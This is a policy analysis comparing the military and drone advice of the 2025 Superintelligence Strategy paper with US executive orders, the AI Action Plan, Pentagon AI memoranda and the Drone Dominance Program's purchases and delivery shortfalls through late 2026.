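# US Military AI and Drone Measures of 2025 Compared with the Superintelligence Strategy

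## The Superintelligence Strategy's military advice and the US measures of 2025

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on how states should handle AI that may come to outperform people at nearly every mental task. Most of it concerns deterrence between great powers and keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, but one short section gives advice on military strength. Over the next ten months the US government took measures in many of the same areas. President Trump signed orders on drones, the Pentagon signed contracts with four AI companies, the White House published an AI Action Plan with a chapter on defense, and the Pentagon issued its own AI strategy. Some of these measures resemble the paper's advice, and others differ from it in important ways.

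According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the paper's authors were Hendrycks, who directed the center, a nonprofit research group; Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Wang, chief executive of Scale AI. Scale AI supplies training data to AI developers and also works for the Department of Defense (DoD).

Superintelligence Strategy proposes a strategy with three parts. Deterrence is meant to stop any state from using AI to gain a monopoly on power. Nonproliferation is meant to keep AI chips, trained models and their most dangerous abilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Under competitiveness, a state should strengthen itself by adopting AI in its armed forces, making advanced chips at home, admitting foreign AI scientists, writing legal rules for AI agents and keeping politics stable as machines take over more work. The military advice belongs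 to this last part and takes up little more than a page. Hendrycks and colleagues tell readers that the paper's main idea is complete before that advice begins.

The principal idea of the Superintelligence Strategy is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state races to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate all others, it threatens its rivals' survival if it keeps control of the system and endangers everyone if it loses control. Its rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it is finished. They could start by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power of its datacenters, and as a last resort strike the buildings. A state that expects this response has little to gain from starting such a project. The Superintelligence Strategy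 describes MAIM as the existing situation between AI powers, which critics dispute, but says states must work to keep it stable. It recommends that rivals make the steps of escalation clear to one another, build large datacenters far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish threatening projects from ordinary AI services.

### Section 6.1, "Military Strength"

The Superintelligence Strategy opens its military section with the example of tanks. Britain fielded the first ones in World War I, but Germany adopted them systematically and had overtaken Britain by World War II. The paper concludes that a state can make a breakthrough and still fall behind if it fails to work the new technology into its operations. It applies this even to superintelligence, which might design a missile defense able to stop a retaliatory nuclear strike. The country with the design would still have to build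 the defense, and how quickly it could do so might depend on its existing industry.

This emphasis on adoption over invention fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the paper. In an earlier chapter, *Superintelligence Strategy* compares a country that alone held superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, which makes invention sound decisive. The remark about industry partly reconciles the two, since a superintelligence could speed up design far more than it speeds up factories. But a single example from tank warfare is thin support for a general rule, and section 6.1 doesn't estimate how much adoption matters relative to invention. The section does support the practical conclusion that a government that wants military strength from AI should attend to supply chains and military organization now, and not wait for a breakthrough. Similarly, a table early in the paper classes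 the design of military drones as a tame technical problem. It lists securing supply chains, reshaping military organizations so that AI spreads through them, and keeping meaningful human control over command among the hard, open-ended problems.

The first of three near-term tasks in the Superintelligence Strategy concerns drones. The paper describes them as cheap, agile, lethal and decentralized, and so indispensable to any state that wants to keep pace. Many states depend on Chinese manufacturers for key drone and robot components, which China could withhold at a decisive moment. The paper therefore recommends a guaranteed supply chain, and it predicts that large-scale production of drones and robots will become nearly unavoidable for any state that means to defend its position.

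The Superintelligence Strategy recommends pairing autonomous drones with confidence-building measures, which are arrangements between rivals that help prevent misreading and accidental war. Large numbers of these drones can escalate a conflict unintentionally, for instance by approaching a disputed line or misreading an ambiguous signal. The paper's examples of such measures are crisis hotlines and routine exchanges, both of which states used in earlier eras.

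The other two tasks are to bring AI into command and control and into cyber offense. Command and control covers the people, procedures and systems that commanders use to understand a battle, make decisions and give orders. Commanders now receive more data from land, sea, air and cyberspace than their officers can read in time, and AI can sift it faster. For cyber offense, the Superintelligence Strategy argues that AI systems able to hack faster and more cheaply than humans would let a military carry out far more attacks. Cyberattack is also the strategy's preferred means of disabling a rival's AI project.

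Superintelligence Strategy's condition here is human approval, which it defines more narrowly than many advocates of a "human in the loop" do. It warns that an officer who must approve every machine recommendation may end up clicking "accept, accept, accept" without looking. It therefore advises that a person explicitly approve any attack that is severe or likely to escalate, but does not require approval for each lower-level engagement. This is meant to prevent a "flash war", a term modeled on the stock market's 2010 flash crash, in which a small AI error sets off reprisals that spiral before anyone can step in. The paper does not define which attacks count as severe or escalatory, so a military applying the advice would have to draw that line itself, and much of the protection would depend on where it drew it.

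### The US measures and their legal force

The government measures span about seven months. The administration has called the DoD the Department of War since September 2025 and uses that name in its later documents.

- June 6, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14307, the drone order, printed in the Federal Register's *Unleashing American Drone Dominance* (2025). The Federal Register (2025) gives the same signing date for a companion order on airspace, number 14305.
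- July 14, 2025: the Pentagon announces contracts with the frontier AI companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- July 23, 2025: the administration publishes the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) (the Plan).
- December 2025: Trump signs the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which turns part of the Plan into law.
- January 9, 2026: Secretary Pete Hegseth signs the Pentagon's AI strategy. It was one of three memoranda on AI, data and innovation issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), and Hegseth followed them with a speech on January 12.

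These documents differ in how binding they are. In an executive order, the president directs executive branch officials to do something or to stop doing it, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains. In the drone order, for example, Trump directs the head of the Federal Aviation Administration to enable routine flights beyond the operator's line of sight, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). But a president cannot use an order to override a statute or to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, so an order to buy or build may have little effect unless Congress funds it.

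The Plan is weaker. Its three signatories, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, call its contents "policy recommendations", and its chapters list measures under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". The defense chapter contains no deadlines or sums of money, and it leaves open who should do the work. The obvious candidate was the Chief Digital and AI Office, the Pentagon's central office for AI, but the Plan does not explicitly give that office any of the new tasks, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led 'proving ground' in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025).

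In his memorandum, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of the Department of War (2026), Hegseth gives orders within the department. He repeatedly writes "I direct", names the responsible offices and sets deadlines of 30, 60, 90 or 180 days. He presents the strategy as "aligned with" the Plan. A later secretary could withdraw the orders with another memorandum. A contract obliges the government only on the terms it contains. The figure in the headlines is usually the ceiling, the most the government may spend, and actual spending can be far lower.

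The Plan's chapter on defense adoption lists five actions:

- Identify the talent and skills that the DoD workforce needs in order to use AI at scale, and set up programs to develop them.
- Establish an AI and autonomous systems virtual proving ground, starting with a study of what such a facility would require.
- Create a process for classifying and evaluating the department's workflows, draw up a list of those to automate first, and move each one permanently to AI once automation succeeds.
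- Secure agreements with cloud providers and other companies that give the DoD priority access to computing in a national emergency.
- Grow the Senior Military Colleges into hubs of AI research, development and talent building, with AI teaching across all majors.

None of the five deals with drones, cyber offense or hotlines, and none sets a rule for human approval. The Plan does mention drone manufacturing, but in its chapter on industry. The defense chapter and section 6.1 cover almost none of the same topics, though their reasoning about adoption is more similar.

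### Talent and the Senior Military Colleges

Each measure receives one of four verdicts. A match means that the strategy and the government's documents both contain the measure. A partial match means that both address the same aim but differ in the means or conditions. An addition appears only in the government's documents, and an omission appears only in the strategy. The verdicts compare content and do not establish where it came from.

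The US government's position on the importance of AI adoption is close to that of the Superintelligence Strategy. The White House writes in the Plan that the bottleneck for AI is slow adoption by large, established organizations, and no longer necessarily the supply of models or tools. It recommends that the DoD and the intelligence agencies regularly compare how far the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI in their national security establishments. This comparison would measure what the tank argument treats as decisive, which is how much a country uses a technology relative to its rivals. In the January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth likewise directs the Department of War to treat adoption rates as decisive, measure how much its people use AI systems, and have the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release.

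The Plan's two actions on people follow from this, since an armed force cannot adopt a technology that its members do not know how to use. For the workforce, the Plan calls for identifying the skills the DoD lacks and then building programs to teach them. Defense One (2025) suggested that the training could also make veterans more employable in workplaces that use AI.

Six months later Hegseth backed the talent recommendation with orders. The memorandum directs the whole department to use special hiring and pay authorities for AI roles, along with new talent programs from the government's personnel office. Each component of the department also had 60 days, until March 10, 2026, to submit a plan for hiring and developing AI talent, and a decision on each plan was due within another 30 days. In May 2026 Marine Corps headquarters ordered every Marine, active or reserve, to complete a 45-minute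 online course in basic AI by the end of the year. A course of that length can teach people what the tools are, but it is a much smaller change than the reorganization that let Germany make better use of tanks.

The Superintelligence Strategy and the Plan partly match on talent. Both aim for a military able to absorb AI, but section 6.1 of the strategy proposes no training program. The strategy's proposal on talent is in its part on economic security, which recommends reliable immigration routes for foreign AI scientists. It cites a survey in which 60% of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the United States reported significant immigration difficulties. The Plan's defense chapter relies on training and the colleges and has no immigration measure.

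The Senior Military Colleges combine ordinary degree courses with a corps of cadets. WTAW's *Texas A&M Is In The Running For A Federal Military Institute* lists six: Texas A&M, The Citadel, Virginia Military Institute (VMI), Virginia Tech, the University of North Georgia and Norwich University. The Plan's recommendation is aimed at students, although Breaking Defense described it as being about the Pentagon's "war colleges", which are schools for mid-career officers.

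Several of the six responded within months. In fall 2025 the Virginia Tech cadet corps began a pilot with Amazon Web Services and the university's national security institute to train cadets and civilian students in generative AI. Cogbill, an Army colonel who helps run the corps' leadership center, presents the pilot as a direct response to the Plan. The Citadel, also citing the Plan, launched a series of panels, workshops and lectures on AI, and it counts new curriculum as part of the same effort. Some AI work at these colleges began with state policy. VMI's *AI Task Force Report* (2026) places itself in the context of a 2024 Virginia state order that requires public institutions to adopt explicit AI policies.

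The Growing University AI for Defense Act, which became law as part of the December 2025 defense act, allows the Pentagon to set up a National Security and Defense AI Institute at one of the six colleges. The Office of Senator John Cornyn (2025), a sponsor, described it as putting part of the Plan into law. This recommendation was one of the vaguer ones on the list, but it has gone furthest in law, becoming statute in five months. However, the statute provides for an institute at only one college, while the Plan refers to all six.

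This is also a partial match, looser than the one on workforce talent. Teaching cadets about AI serves the aim of spreading it through the armed forces, since many of them will become officers. But the effect will take years to reach the units they join, while section 6.1 is about the short term and does not mention colleges.

### Evidence of influence

A later government measure may resemble the strategy without having been influenced by it. Work on the Plan began before the strategy was published in March 2025. Trump ordered the Plan on January 23, and the White House asked the public for suggestions from February 6 to March 15, according to NITRD (2025), the federal coordinating office that collected the replies. The Pentagon was also already buying AI for military planning in the month the strategy advised states to adopt it. The Washington Times (2025) reported on March 5 that a Pentagon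 program called Thunderforge would use AI agents from Scale AI to simulate wargames and refine courses of action. The Thunderforge contract gave Wang a commercial interest in the strategy's advice. In testimony to Congress that April, Wang (2025) described Scale's partnership with the DoD to equip the military with commercial technology.

Organizations close to all three authors wrote to the White House during the comment period, which is better evidence of a connection than resemblance. The most direct link is the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's announcement, *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*. The fund, which is the advocacy affiliate of Hendrycks's center, explicitly based its submission on the strategy's three parts. It asked for guaranteed drone and robotics supply chains, more intelligence collection on foreign frontier AI, and offensive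 cyber capabilities that could deter rivals from high-risk AI projects. In a separate *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*, the fund's executive director, Varun Krovi, urged policymakers to put the strategy into action. The strategy's main ideas therefore reached the White House in writing four months before the Plan came out.

It is harder to tell whether the fund's proposals changed anything. The most suggestive overlap is that the fund asked the government to collect more intelligence on foreign frontier AI, and the Plan recommends that several agencies collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects with national security implications. The match is closer than chance alone would suggest, although intelligence agencies normally watch a rival's most important technology anyway. The government did not follow the fund's suggestion that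 the AI Safety Institute, a federal body for testing AI models, might turn to enforcing export controls. In June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed and restructured the institute. Its new duties, as summarized in the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), cover testing, standards and agreements with companies, but not export enforcement.

Two days after the Plan appeared, Scale AI made a stronger claim in *The U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), writing that many of the Plan's pillars closely reflected its own submission. That submission was separate from the strategy and more cautious about new export controls. It asked the administration to review existing controls thoroughly before adding new ones and to concentrate on enforcement. The strategy, which Wang co-wrote and which was published the same month as the submission, also calls for stronger enforcement, but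 it adds a licensing regime that would track every high-end AI chip. If Scale's submission did shape the Plan, that would be evidence that Wang's company had influence, but only weak evidence that the strategy did.

Schmidt's connection is through the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a policy group he founded. On the day of the Plan's release, SCSP (2025) said that the Plan's pillars "align broadly" with the group's long-held vision. Its chief executive, Ylli Bajraktari, went further in *Winning the AI Race*, writing that the Plan aligned closely with SCSP's submission and that the group had long advocated actions such as automating defense workflows and the virtual proving ground. Neither measure appears in section 6.1. If SCSP had been asking for them for years, they probably owe more to that campaign than to a paper from March 2025, although Schmidt is connected to both.

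All these organizations gain from appearing influential, so their statements should be discounted somewhat. The government has been much less specific. A senior White House official told reporters that the public responses "ultimately were reflected in the report", according to DefenseScoop, but did not tie any recommendation to any submission. NITRD counted 10,068 responses. With that many, nearly every measure in the Plan was probably requested by several groups, and hundreds could have made a general request such as better AI training for the workforce. Stronger proof would be a draft that shows the borrowing, or an official who names the strategy as a source. Without either, the evidence shows that these organizations had access and made their case, but not that they changed what the government did.

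## Drones: the June 2025 orders and the effort to build without Chinese parts

US policy is closer to the military advice in the Superintelligence Strategy on drones than on most other subjects. Both aim for large numbers of drones from a supply chain that China cannot cut off. By December 2026, the Trump administration had followed the drone order with a ban on new foreign drone models, tariffs of up to 100% and a $1.1 billion purchasing program. Delivery records from 2026 suggest that, so far, US companies can only slowly build large numbers of attack drones without Chinese parts.

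### The drone order section by section

The text in the Federal Register has ten sections, and most of them concern civil aviation. In section 1 Trump justifies the order by productivity, jobs and commercial uses of drones, and adds that a strong domestic industry would reduce reliance on foreign sources. The White House also blamed unfair foreign competition for discouraging American manufacturers. After two short sections of definitions and general policy, the instructions begin:

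- Section 4 covers commercial flights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must propose a rule for routine flights beyond the operator's line of sight within 30 days and publish the final version within 240. It must also start using AI tools within 120 days to speed up its review of waiver requests.
- Section 5 requires an updated plan for bringing civil drones into shared airspace, and full use of the FAA's drone test ranges.
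- Section 6 sets up a three-year pilot program, with at least five projects, for electric aircraft that take off and land vertically.
- Section 7 deals with the drone supply chain.
- Section 8 promotes exports of civil drones. The Commerce Department must review its export controls within 90 days, and several agencies must support foreign sales with loans, guarantees and other financing.
- Section 9 deals with what the Pentagon buys and how it trains.

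A general provision in Section 10 makes the order subject to available appropriations. The order sets no production target and provides no money.

Agencies had already begun several of these tasks. The law firm Wiley's *New Drone Executive Orders Seek to Bolster U.S. Innovation and Airspace Security* (2025) notes that the FAA had recently sent its line-of-sight rule to the White House for review, so the order mainly set a deadline for work in progress. Parts of section 7 also mainly set deadlines for existing work.

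Section 7 requires all federal agencies to prefer drones made in the United States over foreign ones as far as the law permits. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that assesses supply-chain risks in government purchases, had 30 days to publish a list of foreign companies that pose such risks. The secretary of commerce had 90 days to act against foreign control of the drone supply chain, and Trump named new rules and investigations as ways to do so.

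Section 9 builds on an existing law and an existing list. Section 848 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020 barred the Pentagon from buying or operating Chinese drones and drones with certain Chinese components, subject to exemptions and waivers. The Blue UAS (unmanned aircraft system) List is a catalog of drones and components that the Pentagon has cleared for military purchase. At the time, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, kept the list. Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to expand it to all drones and critical components that comply with section 848, "to the fullest extent practicable", and told it to update the list every month. Military bases were to let drones on the list fly without a special exception. The Pentagon also had to prioritize compliant drones from US companies over all others, and to use waivers only when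 a mission absolutely required them. Each military department had to identify existing programs that drones could replace at lower cost or with greater lethality.

Two of these instructions are in tension. Trump tells the Pentagon to apply the ban on Chinese parts almost without exception, and in the next line to make sure that compliance does not hold back the rapid adoption of drones. Chinese parts are the cheapest and most plentiful, so a military that refuses them will probably get fewer drones, and get them later, until other suppliers catch up. The order includes no rule for choosing between the two aims. In its largest purchases since then, the Pentagon has kept the ban and accepted the delays.

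### Which deadlines the agencies met

The Commerce Department formally met its 90-day deadline by opening an investigation into imports of drones and their parts on July 1, 2025, less than four weeks after the order (Insurance Journal, 2025). It used section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The investigation was only a step toward a decision. The secretary normally has 270 days to deliver the results, a period that ended in late March 2026. In the proclamation that imposed tariffs, *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (White House, 2026), Trump wrote on August 13 that he had received the report within the past 90 days. It was therefore at least six weeks late, and the tariffs came 14 months after the drone order.

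The list of risky suppliers was due on July 6, 2025. A year later, the council's notice, *American Security Drone Act-Covered Foreign Entity List* (2024), still showed November 13, 2024 as its last update, months before Trump signed the order. The notice covers exactly the entities on the Consolidated Screening List, an existing government database of restricted foreign parties, so the council had not added any drone companies on its own judgment. Congress had already required the list by law, as Wiley notes, and the order was apparently meant to speed it up, but there is little sign that it did.

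The change to export controls was also late, by more than eleven months past the 90-day deadline. Commerce's export-control bureau published a final rule easing controls on commercial drones on August 13, 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026).

It is harder to judge whether the Pentagon expanded the Blue UAS List in time, because it had to do so only as far as practicable, which sets no clear point of completion. The list has clearly become more important. The Defense Contract Management Agency now runs it in place of DIU, and civilian regulators use it to decide which drones are exempt from the ban on new foreign models.

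### The airspace order, the July memorandum and the AI Action Plan

The companion order on airspace, number 14305, is about protection from drones. According to Wiley, it tells the FAA to write a rule restricting flights over critical infrastructure, a new federal task force to propose responses to drone threats, and several departments to recommend whether the borders, large airports and military bases should come under existing counter-drone powers. It also calls for a national center to train police and federal officers to stop drones, in preparation for the 2026 World Cup and the 2028 Olympics. The order goes beyond what the Superintelligence Strategy recommends, since the paper's military section treats drones as weapons to acquire and contains no advice on policing them at home.

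In July 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth followed the drone order with a memorandum on drone dominance for the armed forces. The memorandum led fairly directly to the purchases of 2026. Col. Nicholas Ryan, an Army official responsible for drones, says in the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable with Col. Nicholas Ryan* that he served on Hegseth's drone dominance team from the first draft of the memorandum through to the contests the Pentagon now uses to choose what to buy.

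The AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 added very little. Its only action on drone manufacturing is to bring companies and government together to identify supply-chain problems facing American makers of robots and drones. The Commerce Department had already been investigating the same problem for three weeks, and its investigation could lead to import restrictions. However, the Plan's action includes robots, which the drone order leaves out.

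### Import limits and tariffs

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorize radio equipment before companies can sell it in the United States, imposed the first broad limit on imports. On December 22, 2025, it placed all foreign-produced drones and critical drone components on its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. It acted on a finding by several national security agencies (FCC, 2026). Equipment on the list cannot receive new authorizations, so the measure works as a ban on new models. The FCC stressed in a fact sheet that day that people could keep using drones it had already authorized.

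The FCC soon made exceptions. In January 2026, on the Pentagon's advice, it exempted until January 1, 2027 everything on the Blue UAS List and all domestic products as defined by federal purchasing rules. In March it began exempting individual foreign products whose makers had conditional approval from the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security. In July 2026 it extended the January exemptions by a year and removed the end date for conditional approvals, which now last as long as the maker carries out its plan to move production to the United States and the product passes updated vetting. On the same day it asked for comment on banning commercial sales of foreign-made military-grade drones.

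The exceptions make the ban much less drastic than it first appeared. A foreign company can keep access to the American market by agreeing to build there, and the Pentagon can keep buying allied products it has vetted. The extension to 2028 may mean that officials did not expect domestic suppliers to be ready by 2027, although the notice gives no such reason.

The August 2026 proclamation then added tariffs. Importers pay a 100% duty on docking stations, certain critical components, drones with thermal cameras and drones with a maximum takeoff weight above 25 kilograms. The duty on lighter drones is 25%. Both rates took effect on September 3, only a day after the customs agency issued its filing instructions, according to the customs broker GHY's *U.S. Imposes New Section 232 Tariffs on Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Components* (2026). A 25% duty on a further group of components begins on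 February 9, 2027. Trump delayed that duty to give companies time to start making the parts in the United States. Products on the Blue UAS List and their components are exempt from all the new duties until the same date.

The proclamation caps duties at 15% on products from the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland and Liechtenstein, and at 10% on British products, if substantially all the critical components and technology come from these countries or the United States. A company with an approved plan for a US drone factory can import drones and parts without paying these duties while it builds the factory.

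These measures address more than the danger the strategy describes, which is that China might cut off supplies. A motor from Japan would protect an American drone maker from a Chinese embargo about as well as a motor from Ohio, yet the importer must pay duty on the Japanese one. One argument for the broader duties is that war in East Asia could interrupt shipments from Japan or Taiwan too, and Trump cites disruption by natural disasters as well as by geopolitical events. But in the short run, the duties raise the price of the parts American firms most need to replace Chinese ones.

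The proclamation also reports the secretary of commerce's finding that many American makers of commercial drones depend heavily on foreign motors, batteries, docking stations and electronic speed controllers, the circuits that regulate a drone's motors. The White House wrote in its summary that military drones rely on foreign components too. Officials arguing for a tariff have a reason to stress the problem, but delivery figures from the Pentagon's own drone purchases support their assessment.

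### The Drone Dominance Program

The Drone Dominance Program is the best available test of the policy because the Pentagon orders thousands of drones at a time, forbids Chinese parts and publishes how many drones have arrived. The Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* describes the program as a $1.1 billion, two-year effort to carry out Executive Order 14307. The order does not include the program, and the Pentagon did not launch it until December 2025.

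The program mostly buys small, cheap one-way attack drones, which an operator typically steers into a target using a video feed. Its main contests, called Gauntlets, are held about six months apart, one in each of four phases. Soldiers and other military operators fly the drones, the Pentagon publishes a ranking, and the higher-ranked companies get larger orders. The Pentagon wants to raise production from 30,000 drones in the first phase to 150,000 in the last, cut the price per drone from $5,000 to about $3,000, and field more than 200,000 drones by 2027.

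Gauntlet 1 took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026. The program was meant to carry out an order that favors American companies, but the London-based company Skycutter won. It scored 99.3 points, about 12 more than the California company Neros, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Skycutter had developed its drone with a Ukrainian manufacturer, SkyFall, and the two companies had to redesign it to remove all Chinese parts before it could compete, as Skycutter told Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). Skycutter said SkyFall itself was producing 123,000 drones a month.

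The drone news site DroneXL (2026) reported that eleven companies would receive orders for a combined 30,000 drones worth up to $150 million, or the expected $5,000 each. The Pentagon wanted half the drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. The results came one week after US forces first fired American-made one-way attack drones in combat, against Iran.

The companies did not keep to that schedule. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reported that on August 25, 2026, more than five months after the contest, the program's public tracker showed 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered (60%) as delivered. Three of the eleven companies had finished: Neros with 2,400 drones, UDD (a US-based arm of a Ukrainian manufacturer) with 2,000, and Griffon Aerospace with 1,920. Most of the others had delivered about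 half, and Perennial Autonomy had no deliveries on the tracker.

Even 60% may be a little high, because the tracker marked every drone from Skycutter, UDD and ModalAI as pending inspection, meaning the military had received them but not formally accepted them. Roblin suggests that inspectors may have found problems with the components, or that the delay may be bureaucratic and outside the makers' control.

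Roblin thinks the deliveries were probably late because nearly the whole industry is short of parts that comply with the law, including sensors, motors, batteries, computer chips, speed controllers and navigation systems. Roblin infers this from the state of the industry and does not quote companies about their own delays, so some of them may have had other problems. But the explanation is fairly convincing, because the Commerce Department also lists motors, batteries and speed controllers among the parts for which American makers depend on foreign suppliers.

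Travis Metz, DIU's deputy director, said before the second contest that the Pentagon had ordered about 30,000 drones in Gauntlet 1, but the tracker lists 22,320. The most probable explanation is that 30,000 is the quantity set aside for the whole phase, while the tracker counts what the Pentagon had so far ordered from each company. Initial orders ranged from 1,500 to 3,000 drones depending on rank, and 22,320 drones across eleven companies averages about 2,030 each, which fits that range. The program also promised further orders to companies that delivered early, and in August it gave Neros a bonus order for 2,000 more. Much of the remaining 7,680 may therefore be a reserve for bonuses that most companies were too slow to earn. Deliveries by late August came to only 45% of the full 30,000.

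Gauntlet 2 was larger and harder than Gauntlet 1. The Department of War counted 49 companies with 79 systems at the qualifying round in Michigan. In the final, held in late summer at Fort Carson, Colorado, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 systems from 19 companies, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. All eleven systems tested at long distance reached 15 kilometers, whereas only 24% of the drones in Gauntlet 1 had reached 10 kilometers. The drones have clearly improved, but the two figures are not quite comparable because the eleven had come through a qualifying round and competed in a separate category for deep strikes.

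Perennial Autonomy won the deep-strike category, and Neros won the close-quarters category. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the nine companies that placed in the top five of either category. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had ordered 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial by October 1. Together, these orders make up more than a third of the planned total. Griffon and UDD, two of the three companies that had finished their earlier orders by August, competed again and did not place. The ranking evidently rewards a drone's performance in the field much more than its maker's record of delivering on time, which is a little odd for a program whose main difficulty has been production.

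Officials say the new drones are cheaper than the earlier ones, but the Neros orders only weakly support this. Terrill puts the company's orders from the contests at roughly $100 million, which is about $7,100 per drone if it covers only the 14,000, or about $5,400 if it also covers the 4,400 from Gauntlet 1. Both figures are well above the $3,000 target. However, the total may include control equipment, spare parts and training, and Neros sells a fairly advanced model that can fly itself the last stretch to a target its operator has picked.

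Including Gauntlet 2, the Pentagon had ordered or planned to order about 90,000 drones, a little under half of its goal of 200,000. The 13,440 drones delivered by August 2026 were less than 7% of the goal. The Pentagon scheduled a smaller contest for bomber drones to begin in October 2026, Gauntlet 3 for the spring of 2027, and Gauntlet 4 for about six months after that. If the last winners get four and a half months to deliver, as the first ones did, their final drones will arrive in early 2028. The Pentagon could therefore order all 200,000 drones by the end of 2027, but it would struggle to get them all to its units by then.

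In November 2026, the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 systems that year to Central Command, its headquarters for the Middle East, through an effort separate from the program. More than 24,000 of the systems are counter-drone equipment and only about 1,300 are one-way attack drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). The two efforts are easy to confuse because Owen West leads both DIU and the office that made these deliveries. Central Command already had attack drones before the contests began, and announced its first squadron of them in December 2025, according to Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026).

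### What the shortages mean

American drone production still depends on China. The Pentagon offered money and firm orders, and eleven companies had winning designs, but they could not get enough parts. Roblin reports that American companies can now assemble small drones at prices close to Russian and Ukrainian ones, so assembly doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Ukraine and Russia build millions of drones a year from cheap Chinese components. If Skycutter's figure is right, SkyFall alone makes about nine times as many drones in a month as all eleven winners delivered in more than five months.

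Because the program forbids Chinese parts, its deliveries are a rough measure of what American forces could still get if China stopped selling parts tomorrow. An embargo would not directly halt this production, which is an advantage over drones built with Chinese motors, but the output is very small. Production may also be less independent than it looks. In April 2026 the program published a plan to phase in limits on magnets, batteries, circuit boards, semiconductors and germanium that are stricter than the law, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials*. The plan suggests that drones can comply with the law and still contain Chinese materials.

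Defenders of the program can reply that the shortage is part of the design. Companies will not build motor factories without reliable demand, and American drone makers could not promise large purchases while Chinese motors were so much cheaper. Large military orders that exclude Chinese parts are meant to provide that demand. Roblin writes that officials knew about the lack of components when they planned the contests and intended the contracts to cause a supply crunch that would lead suppliers to expand. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* describes the four phases as a way to expose bottlenecks in motors, batteries and radios and push companies toward fully compliant supplies. On this view, late deliveries in the first year are normal for a young parts industry, and 60% is a decent start.

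Neros is the best evidence for this view. It finished its original order in early July, roughly on schedule, under the same rules as the other companies. It buys all its electronics in the United States and gets its motors and antennas from allied countries, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*, and it plans to make those parts itself in time. In early 2026 it was making 2,500 drones a month and aimed to produce 100,000 by the end of the year at a new factory. So a company that prepares its suppliers early can deliver. But Neros is only one of eleven companies, it had specialized in mass production from early on, and it may not meet its production target.

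A more serious problem for the defenders is how long the demand will last. The program runs for two years, but a supplier who invests in a magnet or battery factory needs customers for much longer. The import ban and the tariffs could help, because they also push commercial drone makers toward non-Chinese parts and have no fixed end date. It is too early to tell whether they will, since both sets of tariffs began after the August count and the duty on the broader group of components had not begun by December 2026. The Commerce Department must update Trump on imports by December 11, 2026, which may give a first indication.

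The two interpretations are largely compatible, since one describes the present and the other predicts the future. The evidence for continued dependence is stronger for now, because it consists of drone counts and a government finding, while the evidence for a growing parts industry is mostly intentions and one successful company. The deliveries from Gauntlet 2 should provide more evidence. The orders are twice as large and the rules on parts are becoming stricter, so if most of the companies deliver on time in 2027, the large orders will probably be a major reason. If they again deliver about half, it will be hard to keep describing the shortage as a useful stage.

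### Eric Schmidt's drone companies

Eric Schmidt, one of the strategy's three authors, has a stake in this market. According to Terrill, he created Perennial Autonomy in 2023. The company won the deep-strike category and an order for 8,000 drones. It also developed the Merops interceptor, which Ukrainian forces use against Russian attack drones. *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO* (Amir, 2026) describes Schmidt as the owner, while Roblin calls the company "associated" with him and with Swift Beat, another of his ventures.

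The connection probably goes back to Gauntlet 1, where Napatree Technology, a company with no public website, finished third. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that a general had described Project Eagle, the developer of Merops, as part of Napatree's portfolio. By August 2026 Perennial had replaced Napatree on the leaderboard, and Roblin suggests that the change may have confused the records and may explain why the tracker showed no deliveries. Perennial also holds a $500 million contract with the Pentagon's counter-drone task force for interceptors and attack drones. The contract has no fixed quantity, so the figure is best read as a ceiling rather than money already earned.

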